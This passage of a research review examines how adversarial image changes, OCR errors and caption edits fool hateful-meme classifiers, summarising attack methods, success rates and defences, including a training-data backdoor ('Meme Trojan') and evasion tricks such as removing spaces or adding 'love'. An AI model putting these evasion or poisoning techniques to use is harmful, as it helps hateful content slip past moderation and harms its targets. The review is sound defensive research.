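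Blur seems to make text harder to read than noise or low contrast does. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 18 kinds of image damage, each adjusted to the same four levels of perceived difference from the original. Six vision-language models answered 100 questions about text in the altered images. The average relative loss of accuracy was 44.5% for glass blur, which imitates textured glass, 26.9% for defocus blur, 14.0% for salt-and-pepper noise and 4.4% for reduced contrast. These models read the image directly, so the ranking may differ for conventional OCR engines.

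### Any error or a chosen word

An untargeted attack succeeds if the software returns anything other than the correct text, while a targeted attack has to make it return a string the attacker chose. An untargeted attack may be enough to hide a hateful caption, since only the decisive word has to disappear from the output. Getting a harmless meme flagged would more often require a targeted attack.

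Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, carried out targeted attacks on Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine. They assumed full access, including the network's weights. Their method starts from the probability that the network assigns to a text *t* given an image *x*. Because several sequences of slices can collapse to the same text, this probability is a sum over all of them:

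*p(t | x) = sum, over every sequence that collapses to t, of the product of its slice probabilities*

With three slices, for example, five sequences produce "hi": h-h-i, h-i-i, blank-h-i, h-blank-i and h-i-blank. The attacker picks a target text *t′* and searches for an altered image *x′* that minimises

*c × [−log p(t′ | x′)] + ‖x′ − x‖²*

The first term is small when the network gives the target text a high probability. The second is the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it keeps the altered image close to the original. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the total, then shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. Song and Shmatikov repeated this 1,000 times per image.

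The test used 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", in 16 font styles. Tesseract read the altered words as their opposites 79% of the time in regular Courier and 88% to 97% of the time in the other styles. The average Euclidean distance between the clean and altered images was about 3. On Tesseract's pixel scale of −1 to 1, turning just over two pixels from black to white would produce the same distance, although the attack spread the change over more pixels.

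The altered images worked only under narrow conditions. An attacker could not reuse an altered word in another document, because the network's output for a word depends on the words around it. The images did not fool GOCR, OCRopus or the older version of Tesseract. OCRopus converts pixels to pure black or white, which removes most of the small changes in grey. Song and Shmatikov produced an image that still worked after they printed and scanned it, but the change was about five times larger, and Tesseract rejected many images with that much noise.

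They counted a rejection as a failed attack, which makes sense when the aim is to make the system read a chosen word. For someone hiding a caption, a rejection would be a success, because the classifier would receive no text.

*Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2018) reports success rates above 99.9% against scene text as well, with a faster way of computing the changes.

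### Attacks that look like watermarks

Computed noise is conspicuous on white paper, so Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, confined it to the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. They attacked an open-source engine for Chinese on 158 lines of text, again with full access. The success rate depended heavily on where the noise was allowed. The engine returned the chosen text 92% of the time when the noise could spread over the whole line, 87% when it was restricted to the edges of the letters, and 61% when it was restricted to a watermark in the middle of the line.

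In *FAWA*, a follow-up by the same two researchers and Jiao Sun, the program automatically placed the watermark over the target word. With this placement, the attack on Calamari-OCR, an open-source engine, succeeded every time. When the researchers moved the watermark about 10 pixels to one side of the target letter, the success rate fell below 50% in four of five fonts.

| Study | Engine attacked | Size of the change | Chosen text returned | Effect on other engines |
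|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Tesseract 4.00 alpha | Average distance of 2.7–3.4, with pixels from −1 to 1 | 79–97%, depending on font | None on GOCR, OCRopus or older Tesseract |
| Chen and Xu | DenseNet with CTC (Chinese) | Computed noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, with pixels from 0 to 1 | 53–92%, depending on method | Tesseract returned the chosen text for 0–20% and altered text for 84–100% |
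| Chen and colleagues | Calamari-OCR | Mean squared change of 13–45 for whole words, with pixels from 0 to 255 | 100% | Not reported |

The amount of change reported for *FAWA* appears to exclude the watermark, since pale grey lettering on white would alone give a much larger figure.

Chen and Xu's results on Tesseract are the most relevant to an attacker without access to a platform's engine. The images rarely made Tesseract return the chosen text but nearly always changed its output. Chen and Xu suggest that the noise either disturbs features that different engines share or exploits a general weakness of Tesseract with noisy images. They did not test random noise of the same strength, though doing so would have helped to decide between these explanations. A watermark with no computed noise changed Tesseract's output for 17% of the lines, so the watermark alone does not explain the result.

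Plain watermarks can greatly reduce accuracy, however. Calamari-OCR read all the clean test images correctly, but under a plain watermark its accuracy fell to between 53% and 77% in four fonts and to 7% in Courier. Courier has thin strokes, and in 65% of the Courier misreadings the output was shorter than the true text, which fits the tendency of CTC networks to drop faint letters. An untargeted attack of this kind requires no calculation or knowledge of the engine.

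### Current engines on imperfect images

These attacks are now six to eight years old, and the version of Tesseract they targeted was a pre-release. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover newer engines but use ordinary image damage, so they don't measure how well those engines resist changes computed to fool them.

Web images resemble memes more than documents do. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a huge collection of scraped images, compared four engines by the words they found, regardless of order. PaddleOCR had an accuracy of 58%, EasyOCR 43%, Tesseract 17% and TrOCR 5%, even though the images had not been attacked. Low accuracy on ordinary web images makes an attacker's job easier and makes attacks harder to distinguish from routine failures.

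The ranking of OCR engines can reverse on documents. In *Reading the unreadable* (2025), a study of nineteenth-century newspapers, Tesseract had a median character error rate of 5% on both test sets, while EasyOCR's rates were 26% and 28%. Document tests could therefore lead a platform to choose a worse engine for memes.

OCR engines also differ in which image defects affect them. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) examined noisy images of clinical reports whose defects people had labelled by hand. Tesseract's error rate rose with blur and uneven lighting, while docTR's rose with rotation. PaddleOCR's errors had little relation to any of the defects. These are correlations in existing images, so other differences between the reports may explain part of them.

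Typical error rates can hide rare but severe failures. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested OCR engines on rendered text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. DeepSeek-OCR's overall error rate was 3.6% on clean text and 3.4% with noise, but rose to 112% with blur because of inserted characters. The median error per sample under blur was only 1.5%, so the engine read most samples well and failed badly on a few. An attacker who can try many versions of an image needs only one such failure. EasyOCR's results hardly changed across the same conditions.

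Recent specialised models still lose accuracy on damaged pages. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on a benchmark of 1,475 pages, each in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and recaptured, for example by photographing the page. Five of the compared models lost 4 to 7 points on the degraded pages and 10 to 13 on the recaptured ones. OvisOCR3 lost 7.8 points between clean and recaptured pages, about half its predecessor's loss. The scores also cover formulas and tables, so they only partly reflect how well the models read plain text.

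Some recognition designs rely more on language patterns than others. Liang and colleagues replaced ordinary text with random letters, so the engines could not infer characters from context. PaddleOCR's precision fell by 4.9 percentage points, while most models that generate text directly from the image lost 40 to 60. Separate recognition may therefore work better for slang, invented names and deliberate misspellings, although Liang and colleagues did not test any of these.

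A separate OCR step can also lose information in the image that a model could have used. Cheng and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash either the image or text extracted by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a recent PaddleOCR model. On documents, signs and similar images, Gemini answered 79% of the questions correctly from clean images and 65% from the extracted text. Under the most harmful of 15 kinds and levels of damage, it kept 93% of its clean accuracy with the image and 80% with the extracted text. They tested only one OCR engine, and another might have narrowed the gap.

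### Defences before classification

A platform can try to repair the image before it runs OCR. Chen and Xu applied several standard clean-up steps to lines they had already attacked. The table gives results for the version with noise around the edges of the letters.

| Clean-up step | Chosen text returned | Output differs from the clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 88% |
| Light Gaussian blur | 53% | 55% |
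| JPEG compression | 56% | 64% |
| Median filter | 3% | 97% |
| Added salt-and-pepper noise | 4% | 99% |
| Inpainting | 0% | 100% |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. With this filter, the engine almost never output the attacker's chosen text, but the strokes were so badly damaged that it misread nearly every line. Inpainting erased the letters along with the noise. An obvious misreading may be better than a plausible but wrong one for a bank worried about forged numbers, but it does not help hate-speech detection, because the engine still misreads the caption.

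Light Gaussian blur, which averages nearby pixels, restored the original reading for about a third of the lines. It did not help against noise inside a visible watermark, where the error rate was 71.5% before blurring and 72.8% after. Chen and Xu do not report how these steps affected unattacked lines, so any loss of accuracy in normal use is unknown. They also computed the attacks without accounting for the clean-up steps. An attacker who knew about a step could include it in the calculation.

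Repair may be more useful against ordinary damage. In *Reading the unreadable*, pre-processing the newspaper images reduced the mean character error rate much more than the median, so it mainly prevented severe failures and helped less with text the software could already read.

Training on damaged examples also helps a little. In *Data Augmentation for Scene Text Recognition* (2021), adding blurred images to the training data raised accuracy by 0.67 percentage points, and adding noisy ones raised it by 0.52. These gains are on standard test sets, where much of the text is clean, so they may understate the benefit under attack. *Adaptive Embedding Gate for Attention-Based Scene Text Recognition* (2019) changed the part of the network that produces the characters. The modified version outperformed a standard one on images with blur, salt-and-pepper noise or partial covering, although the two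 had similar accuracy on clean images.

Running several engines in parallel could expose a targeted attack, since an image altered to make one engine return a chosen word often doesn't have that effect on another. Chen and Xu's figures give a rough estimate of how often the engines would disagree. With noise over the whole line, their own engine returned the chosen text for 92.4% of lines and Tesseract for 19.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 72.8%. But Tesseract read only 15.8% of the lines as it had before the noise was added, so comparing the engines would have revealed the problem much more often than Tesseract would have supplied the right words.

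Disagreement between engines is also a poor sign of an attack if they often disagree on unaltered images, as they probably do given how much their accuracy differs on web pictures. Engines may also make the same mistakes. Khan and colleagues state that Tesseract and EasyOCR made identical errors on every test string, in which case running both would not have helped. However, they also report 59 errors for Tesseract and 79 for EasyOCR, which is inconsistent with that statement. Running engines in parallel also takes extra computing time for every image.

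Spelling correction of the extracted text can repair "mornng", but it cannot detect that "fire" should have been "hire", because both are correctly spelled. Song and Shmatikov considered checking whether the text makes sense in context but expected many false alarms. Khan and colleagues cite work on historical documents in which language models reduced character error rates by up to 38%. However, a corrector may also replace an unusual word that the engine read correctly. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) describes measuring this by printing altered words and scoring the output against the altered text, so that every unwanted "repair" counts as an error.

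Khan and colleagues correct recognition errors without a dictionary. For each pair of easily confused characters, such as "O" and "0", they trained a small classifier to choose between the two from the image. The classifier overrides the recognition engine only when at least 70% of its decision trees agree. This method corrected 87% of these errors, and only 18 of its 783 changes were wrong. Average accuracy rose from 88.7% to 94.7% for Tesseract and EasyOCR, and from 82.1% to 91.5% for TrOCR. However, the method cannot restore missing letters or change a misread "m" back to "rn", and the test used clean backgrounds. The strings were probably also short, since every starting accuracy is a multiple of 1/38.

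An engine could also leave a gap where it cannot read a letter. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) describes a reward that trains a model to transcribe clear letters and partly hidden ones that a person could still recognise, and to replace the rest with spaces. A moderation system could send memes with gaps to a human reviewer, whereas a confident guess would not show that the text was hard to read.

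### From a wrong string to a wrong label

Song and Shmatikov also measured how their attack affected text classifiers. They took film reviews that a classifier had correctly labelled positive or negative, then searched for replacement words, at most two edits from the originals, that would change the label. In one review, "best" became "mess" and "fun" became "junk". They then altered the images so that Tesseract would return the new words. On 250 short reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. On 250 reviews from a different collection, a second classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

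OCR errors can therefore reverse a label, but this attacker had full access to both the engine and the classifier and picked the most influential words. Random misreadings would probably have less effect. Pushing the classifier's score for the correct label below 0.1 required changing about 30% of the words in the short reviews, while in the other collection changing 1% to 2% pushed it below 0.01. These classifiers used only text, and a multimodal classifier may still recognise a hateful meme from its picture and the remaining words.

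Memes also differ from the documents in these tests in ways that could make attacks harder or easier. Heavy capitals may be harder to attack than thin type, since bold fonts generally needed slightly larger changes in *FAWA*. But a photograph can hide noise that would stand out on white paper. Captions are also short, so a single misread word is a larger share of the text and more likely to determine the classifier's decision.

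## Experiments that alter the words in the picture

Tests of OCR software show how often it misreads damaged text, but a misreading affects a hate-speech classifier only if the classifier relies on the misread words. *HateProof* (2023) measured the combined effect by altering whole memes, running OCR on the altered files and comparing three classifiers' scores before and after. Blurring the captions clearly reduced performance on one of three datasets.

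### The classifiers and the attacks

Two of the classifiers, UNITER and VisualBERT, are early-fusion transformers that use region features. To build the third, the researchers joined the outputs of the language model RoBERTa and the image-recognition network ResNet, then trained a small network to classify the result. They tested all three on MAMI, Hateful Memes and HarMeme and altered only the test memes, so the classifiers were not trained on the attacks. The MAMI and Hateful Memes test sets contain 1,000 memes each, and the HarMeme test set contains 354.

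Three of the attacks target the words:

- *Add* prints LOVE in a five-pixel font, in the hope that a strongly positive word will make a hateful meme look harmless. The idea comes from earlier work on text classifiers, and the researchers repeated the test with CARESS.
- *Blur* softens the caption with OpenCV, a free image-processing library.
- *SaltPepper-T* scatters black and white pixels over the text region. EasyOCR finds the region, so any line that it misses stays clean.

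The paper does not give the width of the blur or the density of the specks. One attack may have done more harm than the other simply because the researchers applied it more strongly, so the results don't show which is the more effective attack.

The paper is also unclear about which text was used for the clean scores on Hateful Memes. It describes running Google's OCR instead of using the text supplied with the datasets, but says that OCR introduces no errors on Hateful Memes because annotators recorded the captions. If the clean scores came from the annotators' text and the attacked scores from OCR, the differences between them would include the effect of OCR errors that occur even on unaltered memes.

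### What the damaged captions cost

The table gives each classifier's clean macro-F1 and the change in percentage points after each text attack.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Add | Blur | SaltPepper-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | UNITER | 84.99 | −0.19 | −1.29 | −0.09 |
| MAMI | VisualBERT | 85.00 | −0.46 | −1.54 | −0.77 |
| MAMI | RoBERTa with ResNet | 85.50 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −1.24 |
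| Hateful Memes | UNITER | 63.53 | −0.13 | +1.44 | +1.64 |
| Hateful Memes | VisualBERT | 60.88 | +0.60 | −0.69 | −0.43 |
| Hateful Memes | RoBERTa with ResNet | 63.10 | −0.35 | +0.19 | +1.10 |
| HarMeme | UNITER | 78.51 | +1.48 | −9.99 | −3.89 |
| HarMeme | VisualBERT | 75.57 | +2.90 | −9.42 | −2.24 |
| HarMeme | RoBERTa with ResNet | 73.67 | +0.17 | −5.09 | +2.84 |

Blur lowered scores by 5.1 to 10.0 points on HarMeme and by at most 1.5 points elsewhere. The two largest drops are hard to attribute to sampling error, even though the HarMeme test set has only 354 memes. Changes of two or three points on that test set could easily be due to chance, and they go in both directions.

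Blurring the captions hardly changed the scores on Hateful Memes, so Google's software probably still read most of them correctly. If it had been unable to read most of them, the scores should have fallen towards those of image-only classifiers, which do little better than chance on this dataset. The typeset captions may be unusually easy to read.

The lettering on HarMeme's real memes may be smaller or more varied, and so harder to read when blurred. The classifiers may also have been trained on little garbled text, since the dataset leaves out memes with blurred text. Comparing OCR character error rates across the three datasets could test these explanations, but Aggarwal and colleagues report none. If the rate under blur were much higher on HarMeme, the lettering would be the likelier cause. Similar rates would suggest that the classifiers trained on HarMeme are less robust to errors.

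Nine of the 27 changes in the table are gains. The researchers suggest the training data may already have contained memes with similar damage. That could explain why an attack did no harm, but not why a classifier would do better on a damaged caption than on a clean one. Chance is a simpler explanation for most of the gains.

### Whether the software read LOVE

Adding LOVE never lowered macro-F1 by more than 0.46 points. The OCR software may not have read the word. In a five-pixel font, a capital letter is only three or four pixels high, which leaves little detail to distinguish an "O" from a "D" or a smudge. Without the OCR output, there is no way to tell how often the classifiers received the extra word.

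The test with CARESS also suggests that the software was not reading the words. Aggarwal and colleagues write that the results were the same as for LOVE, as they had expected, but give no figures. "The same" may only mean "similar", but if the results were identical, the software probably read neither word, because two different words would normally shift a classifier's scores by slightly different amounts.

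Alternatively, the classifiers may have received LOVE, and its effect may not have shown up in macro-F1. The researchers added the word to harmless memes as well as hateful ones, so fewer false alarms could have offset a rise in missed hate. The paper does not report the rates of false alarms and missed hate separately, so it does not show that the trick fails.

### Attacks on the whole image

The other six attacks affect the whole picture. The researchers call the specks *SaltPepper-I*, the newspaper-print effect *Newsprint* and the pixel-swapping jitter *Spread*. They applied SaltPepper-I and Spread at both a low and a high setting. The last attack combines SaltPepper-I with the word LOVE. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in macro-F1 among the three classifiers, in points.

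| Attack | MAMI | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaltPepper-I, low | 2.3–6.1 | 0.3–1.6 | 3.7–4.9 |
| SaltPepper-I, high | 4.4–5.5 | 2.0–3.9 | 8.3–16.6 |
| Newsprint | 6.8–14.5 | 0.5–3.8 | 4.6–7.9 |
| Spread, low | 1.2–1.5 | 0.5–2.3 | 11.5–16.6 |
| Spread, high | 4.2–8.8 | 2.7–6.7 | 25.4–28.2 |
| SaltPepper-I with LOVE | 5.3–16.5 | 1.4–3.2 | 5.0–6.6 |

The largest drop in *HateProof* is 28.2 points, for VisualBERT on HarMeme under the high Spread setting, although the abstract describes drops "as high as 10%". The 10% may refer to UNITER's 9.99-point loss from Blur on HarMeme or to its average loss of 9.94 points over all nine attacks on that dataset.

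High Spread left the three classifiers with macro-F1 scores between 47% and 51% on HarMeme. Labelling the memes by coin toss would score about 47%, so the classifiers did little or no better than chance. People may also struggle to read images this badly scrambled, and without a reader test it is unclear whether this setting counts as an attack.

The losses on Hateful Memes were small partly because the classifiers started only 11 to 14 points above the 50% that random guessing gives on a balanced test set. But under high Spread, UNITER still lost a much smaller share of its advantage over chance on Hateful Memes (about a fifth) than on HarMeme (almost nine-tenths). The raw losses therefore exaggerate a real difference between the datasets.

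Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image attacks are "always more severe" than text attacks. The averages support a weaker version of this claim, but on HarMeme, Blur harmed all three classifiers more than low SaltPepper-I, Newsprint or the combined attack did.

The larger problem with the conclusion is that the image attacks also damage the caption, and therefore the OCR output. The comparison is between damaging the text region and damaging a larger area that includes it, so it does not show that the image matters more to the classifier than the words.

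The combined attack is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not say which SaltPepper-I setting it used. It was probably the low one, since on HarMeme the combination hurt performance less than the high setting alone. If so, the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses from LOVE and the specks in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. The two changes might reinforce each other, but specks would make a tiny LOVE harder for the software to read, so the combined version may instead have used denser specks.

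Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, later reused the high SaltPepper-I attack on a newer kind of model, the vision-language model InternVL3-14B. On 2,000 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, its accuracy fell from 68.25% to 67.75%, a net loss of ten correct classifications. With their own method, PATMD, which adds warnings about common misjudgements to the model's prompt, accuracy fell from 76.95% to 75.54%. Both losses are small, but PATMD takes the meme's text as a separate input, and the paper does not describe extracting that text again from the noisy images. If the model still received a clean transcription, the test measured only the effect of damage to the picture.

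### Losing the words while the picture stays intact

Changing only the text helps show how much of the loss in *HateProof* could have come from OCR errors. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) withheld the text of some HarMeme test memes and left the images alone. VisualBERT's F1 score on the COVID-19 memes was 77.6% when every meme had its text, 71.2% when 70% did, 67.5% when half did, and 55.0% when only a tenth did.

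In *HateProof*, Blur lowered VisualBERT's score by 9.4 points, close to the 10.1-point drop here when half the memes had no text. High Spread lowered it by 28.2 points, compared with 22.6 here when nine-tenths had no text. Failed OCR could therefore account for most of the drop from both attacks, including the one that Aggarwal and colleagues class as an image attack. The comparison is rough, because the two teams trained separate copies of VisualBERT and Breiteneder and colleagues do not specify which kind of F1 score they used. It also treats text as either present or absent, while real OCR failures often leave part of a caption intact.

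Breiteneder and colleagues also ran three free OCR engines on unaltered HarMeme images. The word error rates were 52% for PaddleOCR, 55% for EasyOCR and 81% for Tesseract. These figures probably overstate the errors. The paper does not describe a new transcription by hand, so the engines' output was presumably compared with the text supplied with the dataset, which came from Google's OCR. If so, the rates measure how much each engine's output differed from Google's, and some of the differences may come from Google's mistakes or from word order.

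The disagreements still affected classification. In a harder version of the task, classifiers had to sort the COVID-19 memes into very harmful, somewhat harmful and not harmful. MOMENTA, a classifier that Pramanick and colleagues designed for these memes, scored 52.1% with the supplied text. Replacing that text with PaddleOCR's reading reduced the score to 40.8%, even though the images were unchanged. A platform that used a weaker OCR engine than the one that extracted the text for its training data could lose as much accuracy as an attacker might hope to cause.

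The classifier that Breiteneder and colleagues propose lost much less. They first convert the image and the text into vectors with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions. The same small network then scores each vector separately. If both inputs are present, the classifier adds the two sets of scores, and if the text is missing it uses the image scores alone. The three-way results were:

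| Text given to the classifier | MOMENTA | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| PaddleOCR's reading | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| None | 16.6 | 51.1 |

The new classifier scored 1.1 points lower with PaddleOCR's text than with no text, a small difference that may be due to chance. If it is real, a platform with this design might do better to discard doubtful OCR output than to pass it on. But MOMENTA did far better with bad text than with none, so the best policy depends on the classifier. MOMENTA may have scored very low without text because its design assumes both inputs are present.

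This robustness probably has a drawback, because a classifier that adds separate scores for the image and text, like one that averages them in late fusion, cannot represent every interaction between caption and picture. Such interactions are central to Hateful Memes, but Breiteneder and colleagues tested only on HarMeme, where a classifier that ignores them can still do well.

Researchers can also remove the words from the picture and keep the text string. *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026) describes doing this for a set of Nepali memes by finding the text regions with Tesseract and blurring them until the lettering disappears. This is not an attack, because people can no longer read the caption, but it could show how much the image branch relies on the lettering, which *HateProof* does not measure. However, any text that Tesseract misses stays in the picture.

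### Training the classifier to resist

Aggarwal and colleagues tried two ways of making UNITER more robust, separately and together. Neither used the nine attacks during training, because a classifier trained on particular attacks might learn to resist only those.

The method called contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to an original meme and an altered copy of it. The researchers altered images by blurring them, adding noise, shifting colours, mirroring them or removing colour. They altered text with random capitals, look-alike characters and typing errors. The model converts each item into a vector *z*, and the training program measures how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

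*s(i, j) = (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖)*

For item *i* and its altered copy *j*, the contrastive loss is

*L = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / sum of exp(s(i, k)/τ) over every other item k in the batch ]*

The batch is the group of memes that the program processes together. The sum includes the copy. The loss is small if the original is much closer to its own copy than to the other memes. The constant *τ*, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity.

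Suppose the batch contains only one other meme, with a similarity of 0.2 to the original. If the copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the loss is 0.26. If blurring the image reduces the copy's similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.60, and training adjusts the model to bring the two vectors closer. The researchers calculated this loss separately for images and text and added it to the ordinary classification loss.

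The researchers describe all nine attacks as unseen during training, but they used blur and random noise to make some of the training copies. The copies also differ from the attacked memes because the researchers altered text and images independently. A blurred picture might therefore come with a caption that was accurate except for odd capitals, and the classifier never learned from the text that OCR software would extract from that picture.

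The second method, VILLA, adds small amounts of noise to vectors inside the model instead of altering pixels or letters. It adds the noise to the vectors for either the image regions or the text pieces, keeps the other set fixed, and trains the model to give the right label despite the noise. The best version used noise from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution during the final stage of training. Performance held up with as many as five noisy examples per meme and got steadily worse beyond that.

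VILLA's noise is closer to a slight change in meaning than to an OCR error. It moves a word's vector a short distance, whereas a misreading replaces the vector and a missed word removes it. A classifier could be very stable under this noise and still fail when a decisive word is missing.

The combined method averages the probabilities from the contrastive model and the VILLA model. The table shows how this ensemble changed UNITER's macro-F1 on attacked memes, compared with no defence.

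| Attack | MAMI | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | −1.43 | +6.39 | −3.30 |
| Blur | −1.12 | +4.75 | +3.50 |
| SaltPepper-T | −2.05 | +4.35 | +2.56 |
| Average over all nine attacks | −2.28 | +2.52 | +0.85 |

On average, the ensemble helped on Hateful Memes and HarMeme but hurt on MAMI. VILLA alone showed the same pattern, with average changes of −3.22, +2.27 and +0.48 points. Contrastive learning alone lowered the average on all three datasets, by 7.78 points on MAMI. No defence helped against the combined attack or Newsprint on any dataset.

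Much of the improvement on Hateful Memes cannot be recovery from the attacks. Adding LOVE lowered UNITER's score on that dataset by only 0.13 points, yet the ensemble raised the score under the same attack by 6.39 points. More likely, the ensemble was a better classifier in general, as often happens when researchers average two models. Its score on clean memes would show whether this is right, but the paper does not report it. A comparison with an average of two ordinary UNITER models would also have been useful.

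The results on HarMeme are better evidence of recovery because the attacks had clearly reduced performance there, but the ensemble regained only about a third of the loss from Blur and less than a fifth of the loss from high Spread. The researchers attribute the failure on MAMI to poor image quality, citing an average "bit depth" of 4.30, compared with 9.54 for Hateful Memes and 43.90 for HarMeme. Bit depth normally means the number of bits that store each pixel's colour, usually 24 in a colour image. The reported averages are hard to reconcile with that definition, and bit depth does not measure resolution, so the figures give little support to the explanation.

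### Two sets of clean scores

The results for the defences also provide a check on the earlier tables. For each attack, Aggarwal and colleagues report two differences:

*x = attacked score without the defence − attacked score with the defence*

*y = attacked score with the defence − clean score without the defence*

The defended score cancels when the two are added:

*x + y = attacked score without the defence − clean score without the defence*

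The sum should therefore be the same for all three defences. For Blur on HarMeme, it is −11.15 for contrastive learning (−0.34 − 10.81), VILLA (−2.91 − 8.24) and the ensemble (−3.50 − 7.65). In the results, the sum differs only where the defended score was above the clean score and the researchers entered *y* as zero.

But UNITER's loss from Blur on HarMeme was 9.99 points in the main results, so the two calculations differ by 1.16. The same gap appears for every attack on HarMeme. On MAMI and Hateful Memes, the gap is in the opposite direction, at 0.59 and 0.07 points. The simplest explanation is that the researchers used a different clean score for the second set of results: 79.67 instead of 78.51 on HarMeme, 84.40 instead of 84.99 on MAMI, and 63.46 instead of 63.53 on Hateful Memes. The paper does not mention a second baseline.

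The constant gap also shows that the paper's "percentage differences" must be percentage points rather than relative changes. If they were relative to two different clean scores, the gap on HarMeme would shrink by more than a quarter between the weakest attack and the strongest, but it stays at 1.16. UNITER's 9.99-point loss from Blur is a relative loss of 12.7%.

The choice of baseline makes little difference to the large losses on HarMeme, but it can turn the small losses on MAMI into gains. Measured against the second clean score, UNITER gains 0.40 points under Add and 0.50 under SaltPepper-T, instead of losing 0.19 and 0.09, so effects this small are not evidence that an attack worked.

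### A mark planted in the training data

All the attacks in *HateProof* alter a meme after the classifier has finished training. In *Meme Trojan*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied a backdoor attack, in which the attacker supplies some of the training data. The attacker adds a small, text-like mark to a few training memes so that the classifier learns to associate it with the "non-hateful" label. The classifier then works normally on memes without the mark, but it is likely to label a hateful meme that carries the mark "non-hateful". The attacker does not need to know the classifier's design or control its training.

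The mark can affect the classifier through the picture and, if the OCR software reads it, through the extracted text as well. Blur and noise spoil that text by causing OCR errors, so more accurate OCR would weaken those attacks. It would make the mark more effective, because the mark works best when the software reads it correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested six classifiers in two conditions. In one, a person typed in the text, including the mark. In the other, OCR software extracted the text from the image. The table gives the range of success rates across the classifiers for the main version of the mark.

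| Dataset | Text typed in | Text from OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 93–100% | 83–97% |
| MAMI | 90–97% | 48–55% |
| HarMeme | 83–99% | 56–67% |

According to the researchers, the rates were lower with OCR because the software often failed to detect the mark. This makes it more plausible that Google's software missed the tiny LOVE in *HateProof*, but the evidence is indirect because the two studies used different OCR services and different additions. The drop was much smaller on Hateful Memes, whose typeset captions also seem to have stayed readable when blurred. In samples of 100 memes per dataset, Wang and colleagues found logos, mostly of image websites, on 29 memes from MAMI, 10 from HarMeme and 2 from Hateful Memes. Logos made it harder for the software to find the end of the caption.

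On clean memes from HarMeme, five of the six classifiers trained with the main version of the mark were more accurate with text extracted by OCR than with the dataset's typed text, by up to 4.5 percentage points. The researchers explain that OCR picked up words missing from the typed text. The text supplied with a dataset is therefore not always a reliable reference for measuring OCR errors.

Another test on Hateful Memes compared a mark placed only in the image with one placed only in the text. The image mark succeeded 66% to 82% of the time and the text mark 96% to 100%. The marks differed in design, so the comparison is not exact, but the result fits other evidence that these classifiers rely heavily on the words.

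Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that filters the image and text features inside VisualBERT. It reduced the attack's success rate to 27% on MAMI and 58% on HarMeme. The rate stayed at 100% on Hateful Memes, and they present this as a sign that their mark is hard to filter out. However, the defended classifier's accuracy on clean Hateful Memes was only 50.9%, about the same as guessing on a balanced test set. A classifier that labelled nearly every meme harmless would produce both figures, so the filter may have simply broken the classifier, in which case the 100% rate isn't evidence that the mark is hard to filter out.

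## Experiments that alter the caption string

In *HateProof*, an altered meme could fool a classifier through the OCR text, the image features or both. Three other studies bypassed OCR by altering the caption string directly, so they tested only how the classifier responds to wrong text.

### Adding "love" to hateful text

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven text-only classifiers, which they rebuilt from earlier papers and which were trained on Wikipedia comments or tweets. Two use short runs of characters as features, and five use whole words. They altered only the hateful posts in the test sets, with edits that a program can make.

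The table gives the F1 score for the hateful class as a range across classifiers. The "retrained" columns show scores for versions also trained on edited copies of the training posts.

| Edit | Character models | Retrained | Word models | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.43–0.76 | – |
| Two letters swapped inside a word | 0.55–0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.77 |
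| Extra spaces inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 10–50 common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.38–0.75 |

The word models replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker. If someone types "haveagoodday", the classifier receives only that marker. Retraining doesn't help unless exactly the same string appears again. A character model can still detect "good" in the string and loses only the information carried by the spaces.

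The attack in the paper's title removes the spaces and adds the word "love". It reduced the word models' F1 scores to between 0.00 and 0.01 and the character models' to 0.52 and 0.55. Removing the spaces alone reduced them to between 0.00 and 0.01 and to 0.54 and 0.56, so adding "love" had almost no further effect. The weak results of *HateProof*'s Add attack are therefore less surprising, since it printed LOVE on memes without changing the spacing of the captions.

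Longer additions worked much better against the character models. Gröndahl and colleagues explain this as a conflict between prevalence and presence. A post is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but a classifier scores all the words together, so enough harmless words can outweigh an insult. The same may happen with memes if the OCR software also picks up a headline or a shop sign in the background.

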